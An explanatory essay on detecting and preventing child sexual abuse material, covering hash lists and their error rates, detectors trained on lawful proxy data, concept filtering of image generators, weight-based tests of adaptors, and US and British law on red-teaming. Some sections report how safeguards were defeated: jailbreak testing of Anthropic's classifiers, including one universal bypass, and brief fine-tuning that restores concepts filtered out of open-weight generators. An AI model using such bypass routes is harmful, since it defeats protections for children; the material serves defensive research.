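The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should treat the upload as suspicious and review it. After that, the platform may remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. If the operator changes its perceptual matching settings, the next match counts as a first match again. The government's claim that matching works "without anyone having to see it first" is therefore not quite true of StopNCII's entries. A reviewer may see the picture, but only after another person has uploaded it, and the reviewer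 sees that upload rather than the victim's copy.

This is a clever way to work around the missing original, and it works well for obviously wrong entries. If somebody had submitted a newspaper cartoon, the first moderator to see a match would recognise the mistake. It works less well for lawful intimate pictures, because the offence is sharing without consent, and a moderator cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented. StopNCII accepts codes only from the person in the picture, but it does not collect names, so it can do little to enforce that rule. A malicious user could list a performer's lawful work, and the moderator might well confirm the entry.

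Correcting an entry is also harder without the original. Suppose a moderator reviews a match and finds a harmless beach scene. Either the entry is wrong, or it is right and the beach scene happens to have a similar fingerprint. Deleting a correct entry would remove a victim's protection. Ofcom therefore tells a platform that has seen only the upload to treat the entry as wrong only if the two fingerprints match exactly. With a near match, the platform needs another good reason to believe the entry is wrong, or it has to see the original picture. With StopNCII, that picture is on the victim's phone, if it still exists.

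The person who submitted the picture can withdraw the code only with the case number and PIN. StopNCII cannot recover these for victims who lose them, because of the same privacy measures that protect victims from StopNCII itself. Even after a code is withdrawn, platforms that have already received it may keep acting on it.

Adopting a better fingerprinting algorithm would mean recomputing every entry from its original picture. StopNCII doesn't keep the originals, so it would have to ask the people behind 785,000 cases to submit their pictures again. It has no names or addresses for these people, and it told them they could delete the pictures.

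### How many innocent uploads match

Suppose that a platform receives one billion uploads and its software wrongly matches one innocent upload in a million. Almost all the uploads are innocent, so the expected number of false matches is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000.

Published error rates are lower, but they vary widely. The European Commission has quoted an estimate that PhotoDNA produces no more than one false match in 50 billion. Apple, which announced a plan in 2021 to check photographs on users' own devices, reported three false matches when it tested 100 million ordinary images against NCMEC's list.

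| Error rate | Expected false matches in one billion uploads |
|---|---|
| One in a million (the assumption above) | 1,000 |
| Three in 100 million (Apple's test) | 30 |
| One in 50 billion (the PhotoDNA estimate) | 0.02 |

Apple's false-match rate is 1,500 times the PhotoDNA estimate. The two figures describe different algorithms, and a platform can't use either to predict its own system's rate. A looser matching threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

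Software compares each upload with every fingerprint on the list, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false matches if the threshold stays the same. To keep to one false match per million uploads with the IWF's 3.2 million codes, the software could make only about one false match in every 3.2 trillion comparisons. StopNCII's list almost doubled in a year, so an error rate that a platform measured in 2024 would have been out of date by the end of 2025.

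Ofcom sets no maximum error rate. It asks platforms to balance precision, the share of matches that are correct, against recall, the share of prohibited items that the software catches. Platforms must review this balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how they decided on it.

Precision depends heavily on how much prohibited material people upload. If the billion uploads include 10,000 listed images and the software catches 90% of them, it produces 9,000 correct matches and 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 90%. With only 100 listed images, it produces 90 correct matches and the same 1,000 false ones, so its precision falls to about 8%. A threshold that suits a site with many stolen intimate pictures could therefore be a poor choice for a recipe-sharing site.

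At one error per million, a search of all 5.85 billion entries in the LAION-5B training dataset would produce about 5,850 false matches, more than the 3,226 suspected entries that Thiel found. It was therefore sensible to narrow the search first and have somebody verify the results.

### The person behind a false match

Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) lists some of what a user can lose because of a mistake, including access to the service and income from the content. It advises more human review when a platform uses unverified hashes or favours recall over precision. The consequences are much more serious with CSAM, because Murray's changes include a recommendation that platforms ban users who share it, and a report to NCMEC may bring the user to police attention.

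A person whose holiday photograph resembles a listed image has a reasonable chance of clearing their name if a moderator reviews the match. The platform has the upload, and the moderator can see that it shows a beach. But some layouts are much more common than others, so a single entry may match many innocent pictures. Only the first is certain to be reviewed, because Ofcom's measure permits automatic removal after the first match. Users can complain to the platform, and Ofcom counts complaints procedures among its safeguards.

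A user is worse off when the match is correct but the picture was listed by mistake. Suppose a 19-year-old posts a picture of themselves that an assessor once wrongly judged to show a child. The match is exact, and a moderator who reviews it has to judge age from the same picture that misled the assessor. A custodian that still has the file can reopen the decision. If only the fingerprint survives, the user can prove their age but has no record of the original decision to challenge.

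StopNCII offers a wrongly matched user even less. Its *FAQ* says that staff cannot remove any hashes and will not answer removal requests. Platforms may have a separate channel for reporting bad entries, and Ofcom expects them to seek the removal of any entry they find is wrong. But a user has to persuade each platform individually, without being able to see the entry or learn who submitted it.

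## The case for building and testing safeguards without the material

A custodian can lose its collection to a thief or an insider, and a list of fingerprints covers only images that somebody has already found. A safeguard that never needed abuse imagery avoids both problems, and its developer needs nobody's permission to work. Employees don't have to look at the pictures, and survivors don't have to wonder whether a company has trained software on images of their abuse. Even if somebody reconstructed training data from the safeguard, they would recover only lawful material.

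A developer can also publish such a safeguard so that outsiders can look for its mistakes, and a small company can run it without the partnerships Thorn relies on. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, show that researchers have worked this way for more than a decade, mostly because they had no lawful alternative. They call the substitute tasks "proxy tasks" and propose a fixed order of work. Researchers first ask police what distinguishes abuse images, then choose a lawful task that captures part of the answer and build models for that task. Police then test the finished model on real images, which no earlier step uses. In their own trial, the task was recognising types of indoor room, because abuse images seldom show public places.

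Proxy data can stand in for a category of material but not for a particular item. An engineer can invent thousands of credit card numbers to train a filter that blocks them, because all card numbers share a format. But invented examples can't train a filter to recognise a particular stolen photograph or copyrighted song. The proposal is therefore to replace the material used to train classifiers and run tests, but keep lists of known items unchanged.

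### Combining detectors for age and nudity

Software can learn to recognise children and sexual content separately, from lawful pictures of each. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* describes a system of three models that find faces, estimate apparent age and detect pornography. A rule then combines their outputs. The results are preliminary, and the system needs more validation before police could use it.

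Requiring both signals raises fewer false alarms than using either detector alone, but it misses more abuse. Suppose the nudity detector catches 95% of abuse images, the age detector catches 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. If they wrongly flag 5% and 10% of other images, together they wrongly flag only 0.5%. The rule can also be wrong when both detectors are right. A family photograph of a toddler in the bath contains a child and nudity, but it isn't abuse imagery.

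The detectors can also rank images instead of classifying them. *Data-efficient deep learning* combines a pornography detector and an age classifier in both ways, and the ranking lets an investigator open the most suspicious files first. The training data included two million pornographic images and 80,000 faces labelled by apparent age. The test data included 5,000 real abuse images.

The most informative published test is *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), from Brazil. It uses seven models that recognise features such as nudity, age, body pose, objects and rooms. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small final classifier uses all the lists to decide whether the image shows abuse. The Brazilian Federal Police hold the test collection of 2,138 images, 836 of them abuse imagery, and only the police member of the team had access to it.

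The headline result is a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, which is the average of the share of abuse images correctly flagged and the share of other images correctly passed. But the team measured this on the same images it used to choose the best combination of models. Balanced accuracy fell to 87.0% on images set aside for the final test, where the system missed about one abuse image in six and wrongly flagged about one in ten of the others. A system with these error rates could help an officer sort a seized hard drive. On a platform with a million innocent uploads, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, though the true number might be lower because the test contained much more pornography than most platforms receive.

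The nudity model alone scored 90.5% on the images used for choosing, so the other models added little. The age model alone scored between 52% and 59%, where guessing would score 50%. Ernesto and colleagues suspect this is because the collection contains only 286 pictures of adult pornography. Nudity is a strong clue to abuse in that collection but would be a poor one on a pornography site. The collection also counts only children up to 13, so the test leaves out the older teenagers whose ages assessors find hardest to judge.

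Earlier systems had been tried on the same collection:

| System | Final layer trained on abuse images? | Accuracy | Abuse images caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detector alone | No | 57.4% | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| Pornography detector with age estimator | No | 79.8% | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Indoor-room model | No | 65.4% | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| General-purpose image model | Yes | 87.0% | 85.5% | 83.3% |
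| Seven lawful models combined | Yes | 90.0% | 87.5% | 88.6% |

The last two rows give balanced accuracy averaged over five rounds of testing, and the others give ordinary accuracy, so small differences mean little. Nobody chose the general-purpose model in the fourth row with abuse in mind, yet it was more accurate than all three systems above it once its final layer was trained on real abuse images. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the real images rather than from a careful choice of substitutes. Ernesto and colleagues treat that final layer as too sensitive to distribute, but they can publish the layers beneath it.

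### Against detectors trained on real images

Nobody has published a direct comparison between proxy detectors and the commercial classifiers trained on confirmed CSAM. Ernesto and colleagues list three other research systems with accuracies of 88%, 92.7% and 93.1%, but each team used its own restricted collection, so the figures are not comparable.

François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, argue that detectors trained on real material catch more abuse images, including ones in which the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit, but they give no figures. They say an engineer choosing between products usually cannot find out which method a vendor uses. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), which describes classifiers built on images annotated by experts at the Polish hotline Dyżurnet, also argues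 that adult pornography alone is incomplete as training data. Both arguments are plausible, since a detector can hardly learn a sign of abuse that never appears in lawful pictures. The number of images this affects is unknown.

Lawful substitutes for abuse imagery can also wrong the people they depict. Researchers have collected children's faces from the internet to train age estimators, and Coelho and colleagues point out that UNICEF strongly advises against collecting such images without proper consent. Pornography gathered from the web may include pictures that the people in them never agreed to share.

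### Training on examples written from rules

Text presents a similar problem. A classifier that stops a language model from explaining how to make chemical weapons needs examples of such explanations, and keeping a library of real ones would be dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to do without the library.

They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. It allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model then wrote large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds, and software varied them by changing their language and style. The team trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

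The team tested the result on 10,000 synthetic attacks, of which 86% succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an earlier trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a single method that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. When Anthropic opened the improved version to the public in February 2025, a participant found such a method.

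These results compare protection with no protection, so they don't show whether a classifier trained on real weapons instructions would have done better. But written rules have an advantage over a collection of originals, because developers who discover a gap can add a sentence to the constitution and generate new examples.

Synthetic examples can still be stolen. If the answers about chemical weapons are accurate, the thief gets usable instructions. Vague or wrong answers would give the thief little, but the classifier may then learn to recognise only answers like those. The developer can reduce the risk by deleting the examples after training, since it can use the rules to generate more, but it must then keep and guard a model that will write such answers on request.

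The method fails for abuse imagery. Software could generate pictures from a written description of what the law prohibits, but British law treats an AI-generated abuse image like a photograph, so the developer would be creating the material the method is meant to avoid. Written rules could still help with text, for example in training a filter to recognise requests for such images.

### Removing an ingredient from the training data

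A developer can also try to build an image generator that can't produce abuse imagery. Removing known CSAM from the training data isn't enough, because a model that has learned separately what children look like and what pornography looks like may be able to combine them. Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

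Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether filtering pictures of children out of training data works. They first compared more than 20 ways of finding these pictures, using the image, its caption or both. The best method found 93.9% of them but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. They used it to filter a public set of 2.3 million captioned images, which left roughly 9,800 pictures of children out of about 160,000. On a larger set of 34 million images, it caught 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000.

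The team then trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered sets. They could not lawfully test for CSAM, so they tested for a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

The measure of difficulty was the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

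1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

The model trained on the smaller filtered set needed 12 attempts, a success rate of about 23% per attempt, and the model trained on the larger set needed nine. With an automated search for better prompts, they needed nine and seven attempts respectively. Elissa Redmiles, a co-author, had earlier described a preliminary version of the finding, in which a model could still produce the combined concept after about 94% of the training images for one component had been removed.

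Filtering made the children in the models' pictures look older, about 15 on average instead of seven or eight. But a 15-year-old is still legally a child, and a user can make a dozen attempts in minutes. Ana-Maria Creţu told CISPA, the German security research centre where she works, that filtering is "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

The defence is even weaker when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. After brief training on pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Better filtering would not solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues took a generator released before a particular Pokémon character existed. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after brief training on 200 pictures of it, the generator showed the character wearing glasses in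 87 of 100 attempts. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models that companies keep on their own servers and none to models whose weights are public.

The experiment doesn't show how easily the same models would combine children with sexual content. The raters saw clothed children with visible faces, and abuse imagery is more complicated than a pair of glasses, so the real combination may be harder to produce. Still, the test shows that filtering did not remove the concept of a child from the models, which was its whole purpose. The experiment tested filtering alone, while a company that runs its own model can add other defences, such as checks on prompts and finished pictures.

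Removing every person from the training data would be more reliable. OpenAI researchers did this with an early image generator and then could not get it to produce people at all, but few customers would want such a product. Even the narrower filter, which removed 27% of the smaller training set, had side effects. The larger filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and raters judged the mothers drawn by both filtered models to be older.

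*Pristine Models* (2026) tries to reduce this cost for concepts such as celebrities, copyrighted characters and weapons. It compares a "full model" trained on everything with a "safe model" trained only on images without the unwanted concept, and aims to combine the full model's picture quality with the safe model's safety. The safe model loses quality because those images are excluded, so a developer who wants to use them to recover that quality has to keep them, which is acceptable for pictures of celebrities but not for abuse imagery.

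### Gaussian probing

Someone has to test what a finished generator can do, usually by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it produce what it should refuse. Red teaming for CSAM carries the legal risk that kept British developers from testing, and in some countries even a failed attempt to generate it is a crime.

The problem is most pressing on websites where people share adaptors. These are small files, usually LoRAs, that change a generator's weights to specialise it in a style, a subject or a person. Offenders make adaptors for generating abuse imagery, sometimes of a particular child. Users of one site, Civitai, have trained hundreds of thousands of adaptors of all kinds in one month, far too many to test by hand.

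Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a test that produces no pictures. Three of the team work at Thorn. An image generator normally starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears, usually guided by a prompt. Their method, Gaussian probing, uses the noise without the prompt:

1. Load the adaptor into the image model it was made for.
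2. Give the model a random input, a grid of numbers drawn from a bell curve (the Gaussian distribution).
3. Run 30 steps of noise removal. At each step, record the activations, which are the numbers passing through a chosen layer inside the model. Never convert the result into an image.
4. Average the activations over the steps, repeat with many random inputs, and average again.
5. Give the final list of numbers to a simple linear classifier that has learned from labelled adaptors.

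Steps 2 to 4 amount to

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ),

where Δ is the adaptor, νⱼ is the j-th of m random inputs, T is the number of steps and Hₜ is the list of activations at step t. With 1,024 inputs and 30 steps, the model runs 30,720 times for each adaptor.

This should work because a small change Δ to the weights shifts the activations by a roughly fixed amount for each input: H(Δ) − H(0) ≈ J·Δ, where H(0) is the activation without the adaptor and J measures how sensitive the layer is to each weight. Any one input gives a noisy reading, but averaging over many inputs keeps whatever the adaptor does consistently, such as pushing every picture towards the same kind of content.

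Tuning the inputs could probably separate the classes better. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against it because tuned inputs might steer a model towards producing abuse imagery, and a court might see that as intent.

#### The controlled study

The team first used lawful material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, using three image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev, which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not use those settings to tell the two classes apart.

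Gaussian probing separated the classes almost perfectly, and so did a simpler method that uses only a compressed version of the adaptor's weights. When the team held back whole datasets for the test, the simpler method did better than Gaussian probing on two of the three models.

A further experiment showed why that result was misleading. The team tested whether each method could tell apart adaptors trained on two collections of ordinary pictures. A method that detects pornography should fail at this, since neither collection contains any. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, Gaussian probing did little better than chance. The simpler method succeeded, so it had partly learned to recognise datasets. On SDXL, Gaussian probing also picked up some traces of the dataset.

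In tests on just over 1,000 adaptors from Civitai, the team found another shortcut. Makers of pornographic adaptors tended to use settings that change the weights more, and the simpler method relied on the size of the change. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful adaptor above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. When the team evened out the sizes, the simpler method's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

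#### Adaptors trained on abuse imagery

In the final test, the classifier had to label adaptors as ordinary, pornographic or abuse-trained. The ordinary and pornographic ones came from Civitai. Gaussian probing caught every abuse-trained adaptor, but there were few of them. If a classifier catches all n adaptors in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound p on its miss rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

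| Image model | Abuse-trained adaptors | Caught | Miss rate still plausible | Random inputs per adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | up to 15% | 512 |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | up to 8% | 512 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | up to 4% | 4 |

These limits are valid only if the adaptors in the test resemble those in circulation, and they may not. All the abuse-trained adaptors reached the researchers by a different route from the others, and if their makers shared tools or habits, the classifier could have learned to detect those instead of the content. The controlled study showed that random inputs make this less likely, but 18 examples are too few to rule it out. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the classes can be separated, and do not claim near-perfect detection in real use.

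The false alarm rate for ordinary adaptors was under 1% on the two smaller models and 4.21% on FLUX.1-dev. At that rate, a site that received 100,000 ordinary FLUX.1-dev adaptors would wrongly flag about 4,200. If it also caught 100 abuse-trained ones, only about one flag in 43 would be correct. Moderators can check a doubtful fingerprint match by looking at the upload, but they can't generate a picture to check one of these flags.

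That difficulty already affects the published figures. The classifier marked about 2% to 4% of the pornographic adaptors as trained on abuse imagery. Some of them may have been, but the researchers could not say which.

The method is also narrow, because it tests only whether somebody trained an adaptor directly on abuse imagery. It does not measure whether an ordinary generator could produce such imagery by combining concepts it learned from lawful images, which was the worry behind filtering the training data.

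#### The material behind the method

Gaussian probing generates no abuse imagery, but the classifier cannot learn to recognise abuse-trained adaptors without examples of them. The study used 126 such adaptors, made from real or synthetic abuse images and held throughout by authorised bodies. The researchers never possessed them and deliberately do not disclose how they arranged access. Withholding those details is sensible because they might help somebody find the files, but it also makes the test harder for another team to repeat. The security rules around the adaptors were also part of the reason the team used only four random inputs on FLUX.1-dev.

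The lawful half of the work also depended on abuse imagery. Pornography collected from the web may contain CSAM, so the team first cleaned its adult datasets with Thorn's matching and classification tools, both of which derive from real abuse images. Anyone who wants a clean set of lawful pornography for proxy training will need similar tools. The tools could not identify pictures of adults shared without their consent. The team planned to delete the datasets and the adaptors trained on them when the work was published.

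### A detector trained only on faces

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have since removed the need for adaptors trained on abuse material. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) trained 300 adaptors on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and trained a classifier to recognise which age group each adaptor had learned.

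Their method does not run the generator at all. In the simplest case, an adaptor that has learned one subject changes a layer's output for an input x by

ΔW·x = γ (a·x) w.

Here a is the cue that triggers the adaptor, γ is its strength, and w is the direction in which it pushes the output. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, recovers w from the weights at any strength. The classifier takes these directions from several layers as input, a total of 12,480 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

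This gave an AUROC of 0.993 on age, against 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Gaussian probing did slightly better, at 0.986 to 0.976, on a wider set of 957 adaptors covering faces, birds, textures and other subjects, and the two together reached at least 0.993. Africa and colleagues also ran the age classifier on 627 adaptors unrelated to people's ages, and it did not confidently place any of them in an age group. When they trained adaptors on mixtures of adult and child faces, the classifier's score for "child" rose steadily with the share of children.

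These are good results for detecting adaptors that depict children, but most such adaptors are made for innocent purposes. A parent may make one for family portraits, or an illustrator for a picture book. To find abuse, a site would also need a signal for sexual content, and nobody has tested whether the two signals would work together on adaptors trained on abuse imagery. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that success on harmless substitutes does not guarantee success on those adaptors, and they invite police and safety teams to test this.

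François and colleagues suggest how custodians could make such tests routine. A body such as NCMEC or the IWF would keep a verified set of images on a closed server. Developers would send in their detectors and get back error rates, broken down by type of image and by the age, sex and skin tone of the people shown, without seeing any of the images. Buyers could then compare proxy detectors with those trained on images of real abuse. The server could use images the custodians already hold for other work, but they would have to keep the originals, including those of survivors who might prefer deletion.

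## Who may lawfully hold or create abuse imagery for safety work

A tester who gets an image generator to produce abuse imagery ends up with the same file as an offender who typed the same prompt. Only their purposes differ, and an offender who is caught can claim to have been testing. Legislators therefore have to decide whether they can exempt good-faith testers without giving offenders an excuse. The main American federal statutes make almost no exception for such testers. Britain has passed an Act that lets ministers choose who may test, while EU law leaves much of the decision to national parliaments.

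### American federal law

Section 2252A of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly possess "child pornography", the statutes' term for CSAM, or to knowingly open it intending to view it. Possession carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the child is under 12 or has not reached puberty. Receiving or distributing the material carries at least five years.

Section 2256 defines the material in three ways:

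- a picture whose making involved a real child
- a computer-generated picture that an ordinary viewer could not tell from one of a real child
- a picture that somebody has altered so that an identifiable child appears in it.

Stored data that software can convert into a picture counts too, so a file can qualify before anyone has opened it.

An image generator's output can easily meet the second description. A defendant can escape most section 2252A charges over such an image by proving that nobody used an actual child to make it. That is hard to prove for a model trained on billions of pictures from the web, since just one such dataset, LAION-5B, contained links to 1,008 confirmed abuse images. A prosecutor might argue that training on those images amounts to using the children in them. The defence is not available if the output shows an identifiable child.

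Prosecutors can also use section 1466A, which covers obscene depictions of child abuse, including drawings, and applies even if the child does not exist. Producing such a depiction carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing one carries up to ten. A tester who writes a prompt and receives such a picture has at least arguably produced it.

The word "knowingly" protects people who do not know what a file contains, but it gives little protection to a red team, whose members deliberately test whether the model will make abuse imagery and then look at the result. A prosecutor might decide not to bring charges because the team had a good motive, but the act is still an offence.

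Both sections include a narrow defence for a person who possesses fewer than three images. That person must promptly and in good faith destroy them or report them to law enforcement, and must not keep them or let anyone else see them. The defence suits somebody who stumbles on a picture, but a serious test would soon exceed its limits. Suppose a model fails once in 500 attempts and a tester runs 5,000 prompts. The expected number of illegal images is

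5,000 × 1/500 = 10.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of ending with two or fewer images is about 0.3%. Running fewer prompts would make the test inadequate, because a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in 1,000. The defence also applies only to charges of possession, not production, and a tester loses it by keeping the images so that engineers can fix the model.

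Section 2258B of federal law shields online services from most lawsuits and criminal charges over reporting and preserving their users' uploads, but it was not written for images that a company's own staff generate. According to Mithani, NCMEC is the only group the federal government authorises to handle CSAM.

Civitai, Meta and Microsoft nevertheless committed in 2024 to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few companies publicly discuss how they do this testing, and Mithani suggests that they may fear the legal consequences. Anthropic did tell her that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but it did not describe their methods. A company whose model mainly writes text faces much less of this legal risk, because the federal definitions cover visual depictions.

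Some states have their own exemptions. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a developer who meets every condition of that exemption could still be charged under the stricter federal laws for the same image.

### Private possession after *Anderegg*

An appeals court has recently protected some possession of AI-generated abuse imagery, though not for the benefit of testers. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hyper-realistic pictures of young children in sexual acts. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing such pictures, and with sending some to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026, according to ISBA's *U.S.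 v. Anderegg*.

The dispute turned on three Supreme Court decisions:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that people have a right to possess obscene material in their own homes.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for material showing actual children.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected the government's reasons for banning material in which the children are not real.

If no real child appears in Anderegg's pictures, the right in *Stanley* covers them because the exception in *Osborne* does not apply. All three judges agreed on this, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, and limited their holding to images in the home that do not depict a particular child.

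This ruling helps developers very little, because it covers possession at home, not on an office server, and it left the production charge in place. A tester also cannot know whether the next picture will resemble a real child. It is rather perverse that, in the three states of the Seventh Circuit, a private individual may keep pictures at home that a safety engineer has no clear right to keep at work.

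The ruling may not last. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, reports that Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law. If the Court narrowed the right to private possession, prosecutors would have a stronger case against people like Anderegg, but developers would still have no exemption.

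### The developer who uploaded NudeNet

People can also acquire abuse imagery by accident. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures gathered from the web to train software to detect nudity, the kind of lawful substitute that builders of proxy detectors look for. Mark Russo, an independent developer, downloaded it to test an app that finds nude pictures on a user's own device, and put a copy in his Google Drive. Google's systems detected abuse imagery in it, and the company suspended his account, which cut him off from his email and other services.

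Russo reported the dataset, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined it. In October 2025 the centre announced that it had found more than 120 images of identified or known victims. Academic Torrents, a site where researchers share data, had offered the dataset since 2019, and the centre counted more than 250 academic works that cited or used it. The site removed the dataset at the centre's request. Google later reinstated Russo's account and accepted that, on review, it should have recognised the upload as innocent.

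The 120 images made up about one in 5,800 of the total, so a researcher could have looked through hundreds of pictures without seeing one. People who downloaded the set unaware of these images did not "knowingly" possess abuse imagery. That protection weakened once the centre published its findings, because a researcher who has read them and keeps a full copy can no longer claim to be unaware of the images. The copy also contains far more than the two images that the federal defence allows.

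Google made the decision without any court involvement, so the case does not show a court punishing good-faith research. But a developer can lose years of email and work without being prosecuted, and the federal defences do not apply to a company's decision to close an account. Google also has good reason to act quickly, because the law requires it to report such material once it knows about it.

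With a custodian's list, Russo could have screened the collection before uploading it, but an independent developer may struggle to get one. The safest course for a small team is therefore to avoid pictures of nudity altogether, but then it gives up the data it needs to build a detector.

### The British offence of possessing a generator

Gullon-Scott points out that British law has no real counterpart to the constitutional protection in *Anderegg*. Making an indecent photograph of a child carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five. The same offences cover a "pseudo-photograph", an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made.

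The law already provided some defences for protective work, covering people who have a legitimate reason to possess an image or need to make a copy to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The IWF's analysts work under these provisions and an agreement between police and prosecutors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* is therefore slightly wrong to call creation and possession "illegal in all contexts". The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, more carefully describes companies as either legally blocked from testing or facing "significant legal risk". A developer might persuade a court that a test served to prevent crime, but would have to make that argument as a defendant.

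These laws covered the pictures but not the models offenders had adapted to make them, as the minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Some offenders sold these models. The IWF found one web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to build or alter a "thing" so that it can produce abuse images or help produce them. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. Having one, supplying one or offering to supply one is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years. Equivalent sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The offence was still not in force in August 2026, because it starts on a date that ministers choose.

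The government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act's wording mostly supports this, because a company that builds a general image model has not made it for creating abuse images, even if users can misuse it. The same reasoning does not protect someone who holds an adaptor trained on abuse imagery. Research on Gaussian probing, a test that examines adaptors without producing pictures, required authorised bodies to hold 126 of them. Anyone in Britain who held such a collection would need a defence to the new offence.

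The Act provides defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom and those who assist it. A person also has a defence if they received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no cause to suspect what it was. The defendant must prove the facts in each case. A website operator that stores an adaptor for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out.

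Directors and managers who consent to the offence also commit it, so a company cannot shift the risk onto a junior employee. Under a separate section, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation is generally guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within their authority. A safety director who approved an unlawful test could therefore make the company criminally liable.

### The technology testing defence

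The Act's answer for developers is in sections 111 and 112. They do not themselves make any test lawful. Instead, they let the Secretary of State create a defence by regulations, and a developer would have to wait for several things to happen before relying on it:

1. Ministers draft the regulations, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish governments on anything within those governments' powers.
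2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft, as section 252 requires.
3. The Secretary of State authorises the developer to test, and can attach conditions.
4. The developer pays any fee that the regulations impose to recover the government's costs.
5. The developer tests within the conditions, and the Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the regulations provide for it.

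The regulations can make it a crime to breach a condition, but the only penalty is a fine. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on each authorisation. In its memorandum, the government compares each authorisation to a contractual or regulatory process. It argues that testing methods will change quickly and that ministers must be able to approve new testers without delay.

The defence can cover many offences, including making, possessing and distributing indecent images of children, possessing a generator, and several offences involving extreme pornography and adults' intimate images. A tester could therefore examine one model for several kinds of illegal output under a single authorisation.

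The authorisation's purpose is much narrower, because the activity must involve testing whether technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to do so. This covers red teaming a generator, but not obviously training a classifier on abuse imagery or measuring how many abuse images a detector misses. Thorn's engineers would still need a partner to look at their classifier's mistakes, even if Thorn were authorised to test generators.

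The Act also leaves open what happens to the images after testing. An earlier version of the power expressly covered "the retention of information" in connection with tests. Its replacement refers only to activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing. Engineers may want to keep the outputs to check that a repair has worked, but doing so creates another collection of abuse imagery. The conditions could require immediate deletion and let the tester keep only the prompts and settings. Those would also need protection, because anyone who obtained the successful prompts could use them to make the material.

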